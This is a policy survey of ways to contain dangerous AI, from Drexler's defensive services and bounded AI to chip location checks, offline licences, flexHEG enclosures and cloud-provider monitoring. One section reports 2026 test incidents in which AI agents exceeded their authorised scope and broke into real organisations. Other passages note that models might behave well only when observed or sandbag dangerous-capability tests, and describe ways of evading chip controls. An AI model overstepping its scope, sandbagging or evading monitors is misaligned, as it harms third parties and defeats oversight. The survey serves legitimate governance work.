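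In section 32 of his report, Drexler sketches four steps for applying this idea to security. AI systems would first compete in simulations as attackers and defenders, with better technology for the attackers and far more resources for the defenders. People would then deploy the defences that won by an ample margin, before any real threat appeared. After that, surveillance would keep estimating the most that each untrusted actor could physically do, and security services would keep enough resources ready to stop it. Nobody would have to find out whether a particular agent had good intentions, because even a brilliant agent would pose only a small threat if it had little equipment.

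Drexler's argument distinguishes great ability from great advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described "superpowers", such as hacking and strategic planning, that an AI might use to take over the world. By his definition, only one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, because its ability must substantially exceed that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler infers that a superintelligent agent would have no superpowers in a world that already used equally capable services for defence. On hacking, he notes that operating systems such as seL4 already come with mathematical proofs of security. These proofs are valuable, but they don't stop an attacker from deceiving or bribing the computer's users.

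People would keep control of strategy. Some defensive reactions would have to be automatic to be fast enough, but Drexler sees little pressure to hand over larger decisions, since AI advisers could present excellent options and people could choose among them at their own pace. He also opposes putting a single well-meaning AI in charge of the world. He thinks it is impossible to define human values in a way that most people would accept or to build a system that they would trust with the job, and that powerful actors would try to stop it in advance. These objections also apply to Goertzel's Nanny.

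The plan requires people to build and deploy the defensive services before a dangerous agent appears. Drexler thought services would come first, or readily could, partly because general-purpose agents would add little value. Companies have since put great effort into agents that carry out long and varied tasks on their own, which suggests that customers see more value in them than he did.

Drexler also acknowledges that a collection of AI services able to develop any software could develop the kind of unaligned agent it is meant to guard against, unless someone prevented it. He considers agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, particularly difficult to deal with. A group of services might also start to behave like an agent through their interactions, without anyone intending it.

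Drexler mainly aims to make the world safe even if such agents exist, so his plan is more defensive than preventive. It shares the weakness of other defensive responses in fields such as biology, where attackers may have the advantage. He calls the plan an abstract sketch and leaves open how rival powers would agree on it. It would also require considerable surveillance, since somebody would have to know roughly what every untrusted actor on Earth could physically do.

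### A guard confined to its domain

The bounded-AI proposal, with its laboratory assistant confined to biochemistry, offers a more precise test of whether a guard is limited enough. It describes a "Goldilocks zone" of systems capable enough to deliver major benefits but without the combination of abilities that would make them catastrophic. For each system, designers would set limits on its effects inside and outside its domain, and make sure people could interrupt those effects in time. The less sure they were of the limits, the more reliable the means of interruption would have to be. They would also have to assess the complete system, because software tools can add to a model's abilities and monitoring can remove some.

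Guarding against dangerous AI may not fit inside this zone, because each extra duty removes one of the limits that made the guard safe. The proposal treats a domain as high-risk if the skills needed to do good there are hard to separate from the skills needed to do harm. It rules out using bounded AI to automate AI safety research as a whole, because people understand that field too poorly to set limits, though it allows subtasks that people can reliably check. By the same standard, a program that estimates from a building's electricity use whether it contains an AI data centre is easy to accept. A system that reads messages to find secret projects is harder to accept, because it needs a good understanding of how people deceive one another. If it must also disable the projects it finds, it needs to be able to break into computers or command a force.

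A reader of the proposal doubted that bounded AI could protect anyone just by being available, since many developers would soon be able to build something more dangerous, and thought it should be used to carry out a pivotal act. The reply was that people weigh the risks and benefits of new AI in light of the AI they already have, so useful bounded systems might reduce demand for unbounded ones. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, accepts that less agentic systems could provide many benefits, but guesses that people would have to give up more than enthusiasts for such systems hope. Any remaining advantage of dangerous AI would give someone a reason to build it, so enforcement would still be necessary, though bounded systems could make it easier.

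### Do models keep to an assigned scope?

Events in 2026 make it harder to assume that a general-purpose model will stay within the role its developers give it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's tests. OpenAI had already concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably carried out a real attack on another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation in July. Anadolu Agency reported the same month, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models during tests that the testers had set up incorrectly.

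These were broadly capable agents, and testers had asked some of them to practise hacking, so the incidents are most relevant to a guard like Goertzel's, which would combine general intelligence with power over machines. The incidents are weak evidence about a program that only estimates how much electricity a building uses. OpenAI's decision suggests that tests can reveal a problem before release, although a model that behaved well only under observation would pass them.

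### Leaving force to institutions

The most promising way out of the dilemma is to let AI measure, analyse and advise while people make the decisions and institutions carry them out. Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger every runner. If cautious developers stopped, the incautious ones would probably end up with the more powerful systems. He therefore wants cautious developers to help contain the rest by using AI they are confident is safe.

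Much of this help would be routine, such as fixing security flaws and producing clear demonstrations of danger. Rival projects might also let each other's AI systems check for signs of risk, if the systems were designed to report only relevant findings. Governments would be responsible for stopping dangerous projects. Karnofsky imagines that companies would first promise not to deploy systems that failed agreed safety tests, and that regulation and treaties would later make similar rules binding. In an emergency, states might act against a foreign AI project as they have against suspected nuclear weapons programmes. He allows that AI might help them interfere with the project, which would mean using it for force and not just advice.

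Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also thinks that AI labour could make new kinds of restraint possible. He expects it to help less than in technical safety research, because restraint depends mainly on the decisions of people and institutions, such as whether a president signs a treaty. The AI labour would also have to be safe enough to use, so this only partly resolves the dilemma.

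Still, better information can change what a government is willing to do. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that could each race to build superintelligence. If one builds it while the other holds back, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise the builder shapes the world order. Each country believes its rival would be more reckless, with a 60% chance of extinction if the rival builds it. If neither races, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between what the two would choose.

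To see what monitoring could add, suppose that a country values its own order at 1, its rival's at 0.5, the compromise at 0.75 and extinction at 0. (These values are invented.) If it expects to win the race, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 if the rival also holds back, but only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

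0.675p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5,

which is true when p is above about 63%. Monitoring that raised a government's confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore change its best choice, even though the AI that did the monitoring commanded nothing. It would not sway a government that dismissed the danger, which, as Carlsmith points out, might race whatever its rival did.

An AI that only advises can still influence decisions. Researchers have debated "tool AI", which would answer questions and recommend actions but leave people to carry them out. Critics argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with a goal would have an incentive to become more like an agent, because acting is often the best way to reach a goal. This worry is remote for a simple measuring program but more serious for a general-purpose adviser whose reports officials cannot check, such as a report that a hidden project is harmless.

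Drexler suggests using varied AI systems to check one another. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of violations. If they are copies of the same model and make the same errors, they will still miss 10%. For monitors from rival countries, the rate would probably be somewhere between these two, because their developers would have different interests but might use similar data and training methods.

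This arrangement loses much of the Nanny's appeal. Goertzel wanted an AI partly because regulators are slow, and a system that waits for officials is also slow. The delay may be acceptable when a forbidden training run takes three months, but not when a finished agent is copying itself between servers. Officials can also ignore a warning, or use the monitoring system against their political opponents. Courts, elections and other states offer some protection against this abuse, whereas nobody could overrule Goertzel's Nanny if it went wrong.

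This approach also works only while dangerous projects are large enough that people can find and stop them before they finish. If someone could train an unbounded agent on a few ordinary computers, the authorities would have to watch almost everyone or be ready to fight the agent after it appeared. Either task would again require a guard powerful enough to be dangerous.

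## Can AI chips be made to report or refuse forbidden uses?

A large training run needs thousands of AI chips, so one way to detect or stop it is to build some of the controls into the chips. Researchers call these controls hardware-enabled mechanisms. The simplest ones report roughly where a chip is. More demanding ones stop a chip from working without a valid licence, and the most ambitious would check during a training run that it follows agreed rules.

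### Finding a chip by timing a signal

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a short message and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark.

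The chip may be much closer, because cables take detours and every device on the way adds delay. Using more landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance calculated for each one. The 1,000 km limit assumes the signal travels entirely through fibre. Radio waves travel through air at about 300,000 km a second, so a smuggler with a radio relay could be up to 1,500 km away and still reply in 10 milliseconds.

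The test also has to establish which chip replied. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that advanced AI chips already contain unique secret keys. The landmark sends a fresh challenge each time, and the chip answers with a signature that only its own key can produce. A dummy server with a copied serial number would fail this test because it cannot produce the signature. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors such dummies. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

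A dishonest owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it look closer only by exploiting slack in the test's time limit. Suppose an approved data centre is 100 km from the landmark. A reply could arrive in 1 millisecond, but over ordinary connections it takes 4, so the operator accepts anything under 5. A chip almost 500 km away could then pass if its owner leased a direct cable. Placing landmarks more densely near likely smuggling routes reduces the slack. The landmarks also need protection, because anyone who took one over could fake its timings.

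The method is cheap for a large chip maker. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for new firmware (a chip's low-level software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates less than $1 million for set-up and maintenance over several years. Both papers cite the same 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, so they presumably count different things. Avellar and Grunewald think the work would take about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates two to four years.

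Timing works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. A chip that disappears from a warehouse sends no signal, so officials would notice it was missing only if they expected it to appear somewhere by a certain date.

A well-equipped owner could also extract a chip's key, put it in a decoy at the approved site and move the real chip elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a way to identify chips without keys. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip behave slightly differently. Processing units inside the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order they reach it in serves as a fingerprint. The server supplies a random number that changes the race each time, so the owner can't resend a recorded fingerprint.

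Tee and Happel ran the program 480 times on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they rented from a cloud provider. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. The result is promising, but a working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips. They have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport and changes in temperature, or that an attacker could not simulate them. The program is also slow for a test that depends on milliseconds. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km.

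Officials could avoid relying on signals by asking owners to present some of their chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner had secretly moved 10% of its chips, a request for 20 would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one that had been moved. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

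All these methods show only where a chip is, not what it is computing or who may be renting it from another country.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing could let officials stop a chip without knowing where it is. The chip works only while it has a valid licence. Its owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a firmware update might add to existing chips.

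Each licence contains the chip's identity, a licence number, the regulator's digital signature and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip.

When the chip starts, it checks that the licence names it, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature is genuine. It then permanently records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts until it has another valid licence. Some designs are milder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for an unlicensed chip that keeps running at reduced capacity, and Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation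 RAND in which an unlicensed chip's performance falls to 1% of normal.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button", because officials could halt large training runs by refusing to renew licences, even for chips they had already allowed companies to buy. With Petrie's example licence, a 90-day run on 20,000 chips would need 14 licences per chip, or 280,000 in all, so software would have to issue most of them. If officials stopped issuing licences, the run would end within a week, unless the company had saved some up. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Shorter licences would make the pause faster, but any fault at the regulator would also stop legitimate work sooner.

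The meter cannot distinguish one kind of work from another, so the regulator would have to rely on what the owner wrote in the application. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because a simple on-off control is easier to build than one that recognises forbidden computation.

Other proposals would count FLOP instead, but a limit on each chip does not limit the size of a training run. A chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would use up a budget of 10²¹ FLOP in less than 12 days. Yet 20,000 such chips could together perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP within their budgets, twice the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

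One proposed remedy is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that they cannot easily pool their budgets. Ansari describes a plan to keep each chip's data exchange below 1 gigabyte a second outside an authorised group. No chip has such a limit yet, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

Petrie's design depends on three security features. The chip must run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, it must reject older versions that lack the licensing rule, and it must have some memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has all three, but its secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence used up one bit, five years of weekly licences would need 260 bits. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new request each time it started, so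 it wouldn't need to keep a record of old licences.

A skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might still get round the check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a sudden change in voltage, timed to the moment a chip checks a signature, can make it accept false firmware. Petrie argues that such attacks may be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, though these obstacles would hinder smugglers more than states. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key would not need to tamper with the chips, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

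In 2024 Petrie thought a fairly robust version might take six months to develop and that, in the best case, companies could deploy it within a year. Two years later Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as a matter for research. Commercial resistance is part of the problem. Nvidia published a statement in 2025 titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*.

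### A sealed processor that checks the rules

Someone or something has to examine the computation to tell whether a training run is forbidden. A foreign inspector who did so might learn a company's trade secrets or a state's military plans. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the examination to a device that every party can audit, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

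Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. If someone tried to break in, a detection circuit would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the world, with access to all data and instructions passing in either direction. It could sign statements about them and combine its records with those of other guarantee processors. A developer could then prove, for example, that it had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or the method. The design would be open source so that rival states could search it for hidden flaws.

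A flexHEG could report on a chip's use, or it could also block uses that break a rule. Petrie and Aarne explain that these functions need different levels of protection. Reporting only requires that tampering with many enclosures leave visible traces. A promise about future use requires more, because a state that openly abandons an agreement doesn't care about being caught. The enclosure must then make the chip useless before an attacker can disable the rules.

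Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could be given the power to set the rules. The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if a required number of the parties named in advance had signed it. Different changes could need different signatures. For instance, a technical body might be able to fix a security flaw by itself, while raising the limit on training might need every government's consent.

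Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might block their chips unless they install an update every three months. This would prevent an owner from keeping an old set of rules indefinitely. But if the governments could not agree on an update, every chip under their control would stop. A list of workloads that the chips must always allow could limit the damage. Another risk is that a majority able to change the update rules might use that power to remove the minority's say over later decisions.

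The rules could cap the compute used to train a model, require a licence above some threshold, or ban a risky training method. They could also require tests during training and stop the run if the model became too capable. None of these rules would directly limit an AI's goals. A compute limit would stop a large model even if it were harmless, and would miss an unbounded agent trained with less compute. Tests could be more selective, but a developer might train a model to do badly on them. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

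### One training request from start to finish

Suppose that several governments have agreed to require a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a safety test after every 10²⁵ FLOP of training. (Both numbers are for illustration.) A company wants to train a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. If the chips run at 40% of full speed, the total will be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a flexHEG on every chip, the request might go as follows:

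1. The company applies for a licence and states which chips it will use, how much compute it needs and how it will test the model. If enough governments approve, they sign a licence with a FLOP limit and an expiry date.
2. The company loads the training program. The guarantee processors identify one another by their keys, open encrypted connections and confirm that they all have the current rules. Any chip with an overdue update stays blocked.
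3. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the licence covers its chip. Without a licence the run could still begin, but it would halt at 10²⁵ FLOP, after about two weeks.
4. During training, each processor counts its own chip's operations and shares the count. By the end, one chip will have performed only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the limit can work only if the processors add up their totals.
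5. After every 10²⁵ FLOP, training pauses for the agreed test. The guarantee processors sign the result. If the model scores above the permitted level for a dangerous ability, the chips do not resume training it.
6. At the end, the company receives a signed statement that the run stayed within its limit and included every required test. Other governments can check the statement without seeing the model. If the rules also cover its later use, the weights leave the enclosures in encrypted form, and only approved devices can decrypt them.

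The company could try to start with a model it had already trained, so that the count began too low. To prevent this, records of earlier training would have to accompany the weights from one run to the next. The company could also use chips without an enclosure, which the system could not control. Even if every chip had an enclosure, the protection would depend on the governments choosing a sensible threshold and a test that the model could not cheat.

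### What existing chips could take

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of adding such a system to AI chips. Building it into the chip or its circuit board would give the best security, but doing so for all the leading designs would take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. That would be too late for their goal of having a system ready for large-scale use by 2027.

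A faster way would be to make the parts separately and fit them to existing equipment. The most promising candidate is the network card, through which a chip exchanges data with other machines. Another company could replace the card with one that contains a guarantee processor, perhaps without the chip maker's help. An attacker could disconnect this processor more easily than a built-in one, so it would still need a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, though this gives much less information than access to the chip's data.

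Firmware and ordinary software would be quicker still. New firmware needs the manufacturer's signature and remains open to the voltage attack. Owners can easily change ordinary software unless the hardware confirms which version is running. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that would produce a credible record of how a model was trained. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining such records with offline licensing, so that a chip would get its next licence only after auditors had seen evidence that its recent work followed the rules. This would need no new hardware and would provide some of what a flexHEG offers, but with weaker security.

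Their rough guess is that developers would accept a 1% to 2% increase in costs under normal conditions and 5% to satisfy a regulation. With strong political support, the acceptable increase might reach 20%.

### The mechanisms a treaty needs most

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and the institutions around it. Seven monitor the use of compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari used a four-point scale to rate how close each mechanism was to use.

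| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks by signal timing, chip registries, customer identity checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counting on the chip, flexHEG, hardware off-switches |
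| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version may be ready long before a secure one. The main finding is that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature. A national regulator can order a company to open its records, and a court can punish the company for lying. But states that distrust each other need evidence that is hard to fake, such as a FLOP count from a secure meter or a cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari found no working prototypes for these. In the example above, the quorum of governments that approves the training run would depend on a mechanism that Ansari rates as speculative.

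Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The total of five and a half to eight years is similar to Petrie and Aarne's estimate for built-in hardware, but Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Ansari's ratings also come from a review of published work rather than new tests. Still, Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and a treaty should not depend on a device that nobody has shown to work.

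The security a mechanism needs depends on who will attack it. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid costs to look mainly for software flaws, which signed firmware can address. A well-funded criminal group might manipulate the voltage of some chips, or measure their power use to discover secret keys. Such attacks could be a problem for another of Petrie's designs, which spreads 10,000 small off-switches across a chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would occupy about 0.5% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that switches this small have enough room for protection.

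A state's laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more that a state might insert a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore proposes that hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave detectable evidence when a state cheats. This is a reasonable standard for a training run that takes months, if other states find the evidence and act before the run ends.

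### What Nvidia and Congress have done

So far, chip makers and legislators have concentrated on location. In December 2025, PC Gamer relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The estimate would probably identify the country but little more. Nvidia planned to offer the software first for its Blackwell chips, which have more security features than earlier models. In May 2026, Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reported that Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of chips, had become available.

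At first, customers could choose whether to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Enrolment was still voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

Nvidia went further on 30 November. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that the company would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces American export controls. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* added that the service already covered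 more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia would also inspect some sites after delivery. Nvidia did not say what would happen to a customer that refused.

Congress is considering a broader requirement, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered advanced chips when companies export them or move them within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with the techniques available at the time.

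The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic on-site audits would also count, so the Act might add nothing to the chips themselves. Another rule would require a report to the Bureau whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, including when there were signs of tampering.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits don't have to be a surprise, so an owner could hide evidence beforehand. The deadlines have also become longer. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement. In the committee's version, the government would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. Rehman also wants the government to record the location and user of every exported chip, because those records could be useful for a future treaty. The bill permits this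 but does not require it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its announcement two weeks later makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, although software that works for cooperative customers might still fail against an owner determined to deceive it.

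On 3 December 2026 the Act cleared another obstacle when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. House and Senate leaders had already approved its inclusion, and people familiar with the talks said that the text had changed little. The Act was not yet law, because negotiators had not released the final defence bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

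Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act both serve export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips away from China and other restricted destinations. Neither involves checking what a chip is computing, so an American company, or an approved customer abroad, could train an unbounded agent on chips that never left their authorised building. Avellar and Grunewald hope that export controls will be practice for a later agreement on AI, but the parties to such an agreement would also need evidence of what the chips were computing.

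## What can cloud providers see of their customers' AI training?

Location checks miss developers who rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells access to them over the internet. A customer in another country can train a model and download the weights without owning any hardware, so limits on who may buy chips don't prevent this.

This gap has become important because Chinese AI companies rent computing capacity abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and data centres in Southeast Asia have since rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

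Renting also helps regulators, because a provider can cut off a customer halfway through a training run, whereas a manufacturer loses most of its control over a chip after selling it. The provider also has to measure each customer's usage for billing.

### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) did much to develop the idea of using cloud providers as go-betweens for regulators and AI developers. It describes four roles for a provider. A provider could secure its data centres so that nobody steals a model's weights. It could record how much computing each customer uses, which would help investigators after an accident. It could verify its customers' identities and check whether their reports to the government match their use. Finally, it could enforce rules, for example by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by shutting down an AI that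 was spreading like a computer worm.

Private companies already do similar work in other industries. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny some boarding, and banks keep records and block suspicious payments. Cloud providers also have a legal duty to report child sexual abuse material.

The roles can conflict, because better security can limit what the provider can verify. Confidential computing, for instance, keeps a customer's data encrypted or sealed off even while the chip processes it. This protects the weights from thieves but also hides them from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope customers could eventually use the same technology to prove selected facts about a training run, as they could with a flexHEG, though this needs more research.

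A harder problem is that the provider and the developer may be the same company or have close ties. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI depended on Microsoft while Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues want the duties to also cover a company's use of its own data centres, so that developers can't avoid them by training in-house. But a company that reports on itself has the same reasons to hide a violation as any other developer, so the regulator would need an independent check, such as inspections.

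### What the records show

A provider can learn a good deal without opening a customer's files.

| What the provider can see | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Who signed the contract | Who controls the customer or will receive the model |
| Chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours) | The most computing the job could have involved | How hard the chips worked |
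| Power draw | How busy the chips are, and when | Which calculation they are doing |
| Network traffic | How much data the chips exchange | What the data means |

Heim and colleagues point out that providers already hold billing information and can get basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. They think this is probably enough to recognise some kinds of job and estimate their size. But a provider would also need access to the customer's code and data to establish what data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

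A provider can learn even less about a model's goals from these records. Suppose one customer trains a model to predict the shapes of proteins, another trains an agent to increase a company's profits without limit, and each rents 16,000 chips for 60 days. Their bills could be identical. Even the code might not show a model's goal, since training can produce one that the developer didn't intend. A provider's records can help a regulator find the largest training runs, but someone else has to examine the models.

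### From chip-hours to FLOP

To estimate the size of a run, the provider multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second for each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. In the example above, 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a utilisation of 40%, the total is

16,000 × 5.2 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

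The provider knows exactly how many chips the job used and for how long, but has to guess their utilisation. The total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 4.1 × 10²⁵ at 50%. If the law required a report above 10²⁵ FLOP, this uncertainty wouldn't matter, because both totals are over the threshold.

Now suppose the customer rents 4,000 chips from each of four providers. Each provider sees about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, so none of them files a report. To train one model this way, the customer has to coordinate chips at distant sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that groups of about 5,000 chips, for example, might be combined, and concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

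The customer could also split the run by time. It could use 16,000 chips at the first provider for 15 days, save the weights, and continue at the next. Each provider would again see only a quarter of the total, and the customer wouldn't need a fast connection between the sites.

People use the same trick on banks when they split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Each provider could respond by assuming 100% utilisation. Each quarter of the run would then count as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the customer would need nine providers instead of four. But providers would also report many jobs that were really below the threshold. It would be more reliable for providers to report all substantial rentals to one office, which would add them up by customer. That office would need to know who owns each customer, or a developer could rent through several shell companies.

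### Telling training from other work

A large number of chip-hours may come from inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) rather than training. Workload classification means trying to tell the two apart from outside measurements. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks and repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights, so their power draw and network traffic follow a regular pattern. Inference load tends to rise and fall with the number of users, and distant groups of chips exchange less data.

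Researchers disagree about how well this would work, partly because they imagine different cheaters. Heim and colleagues consider a provider watching its customers. They think providers could probably develop such methods, but they list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the cheater may be a state with large resources. It says that classifying jobs from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult, but perhaps feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code. They could then record measurements from known jobs and compare later measurements with them.

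According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector must predict how much power a declared job should use on a given cluster, when run as efficiently as possible, to notice that something is wrong. The paper lists both this prediction and the design of suitable sensors as open research problems.

Changes in how developers train models could make classification harder. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which looks like inference to the cloud provider. A developer could also disguise the pattern by adding useless calculations, though this would take extra time and money.

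A classifier can also be less useful than its test accuracy suggests. If, for example, ten of 10,000 large jobs are unlicensed training runs, a classifier that catches 99% of such runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs will probably find all ten. But it will also flag about 100 innocent customers, so only one flag in eleven will be right. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a question or an inspection, but not if it automatically shuts down the job. A test on cooperative customers would also be poor evidence of how well the classifier catches those who are trying to hide something, so it needs to be tested against people who know how it works.

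Slow connections between groups of chips, as in the plan Ansari describes, could reduce this guesswork for providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this approach as especially promising. Its example is a group of 128 chips whose outside connections could carry text to and from users but not the updates that a large training run needs.

### How American law has treated rented chips

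The first American plan for customer reporting addressed dangerous AI as well as foreign rivals. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. In January 2024, the department proposed a know-your-customer rule to do this. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the duty to domestic customers, since an American company could also build dangerous AI. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the instruction behind the reporting duty.

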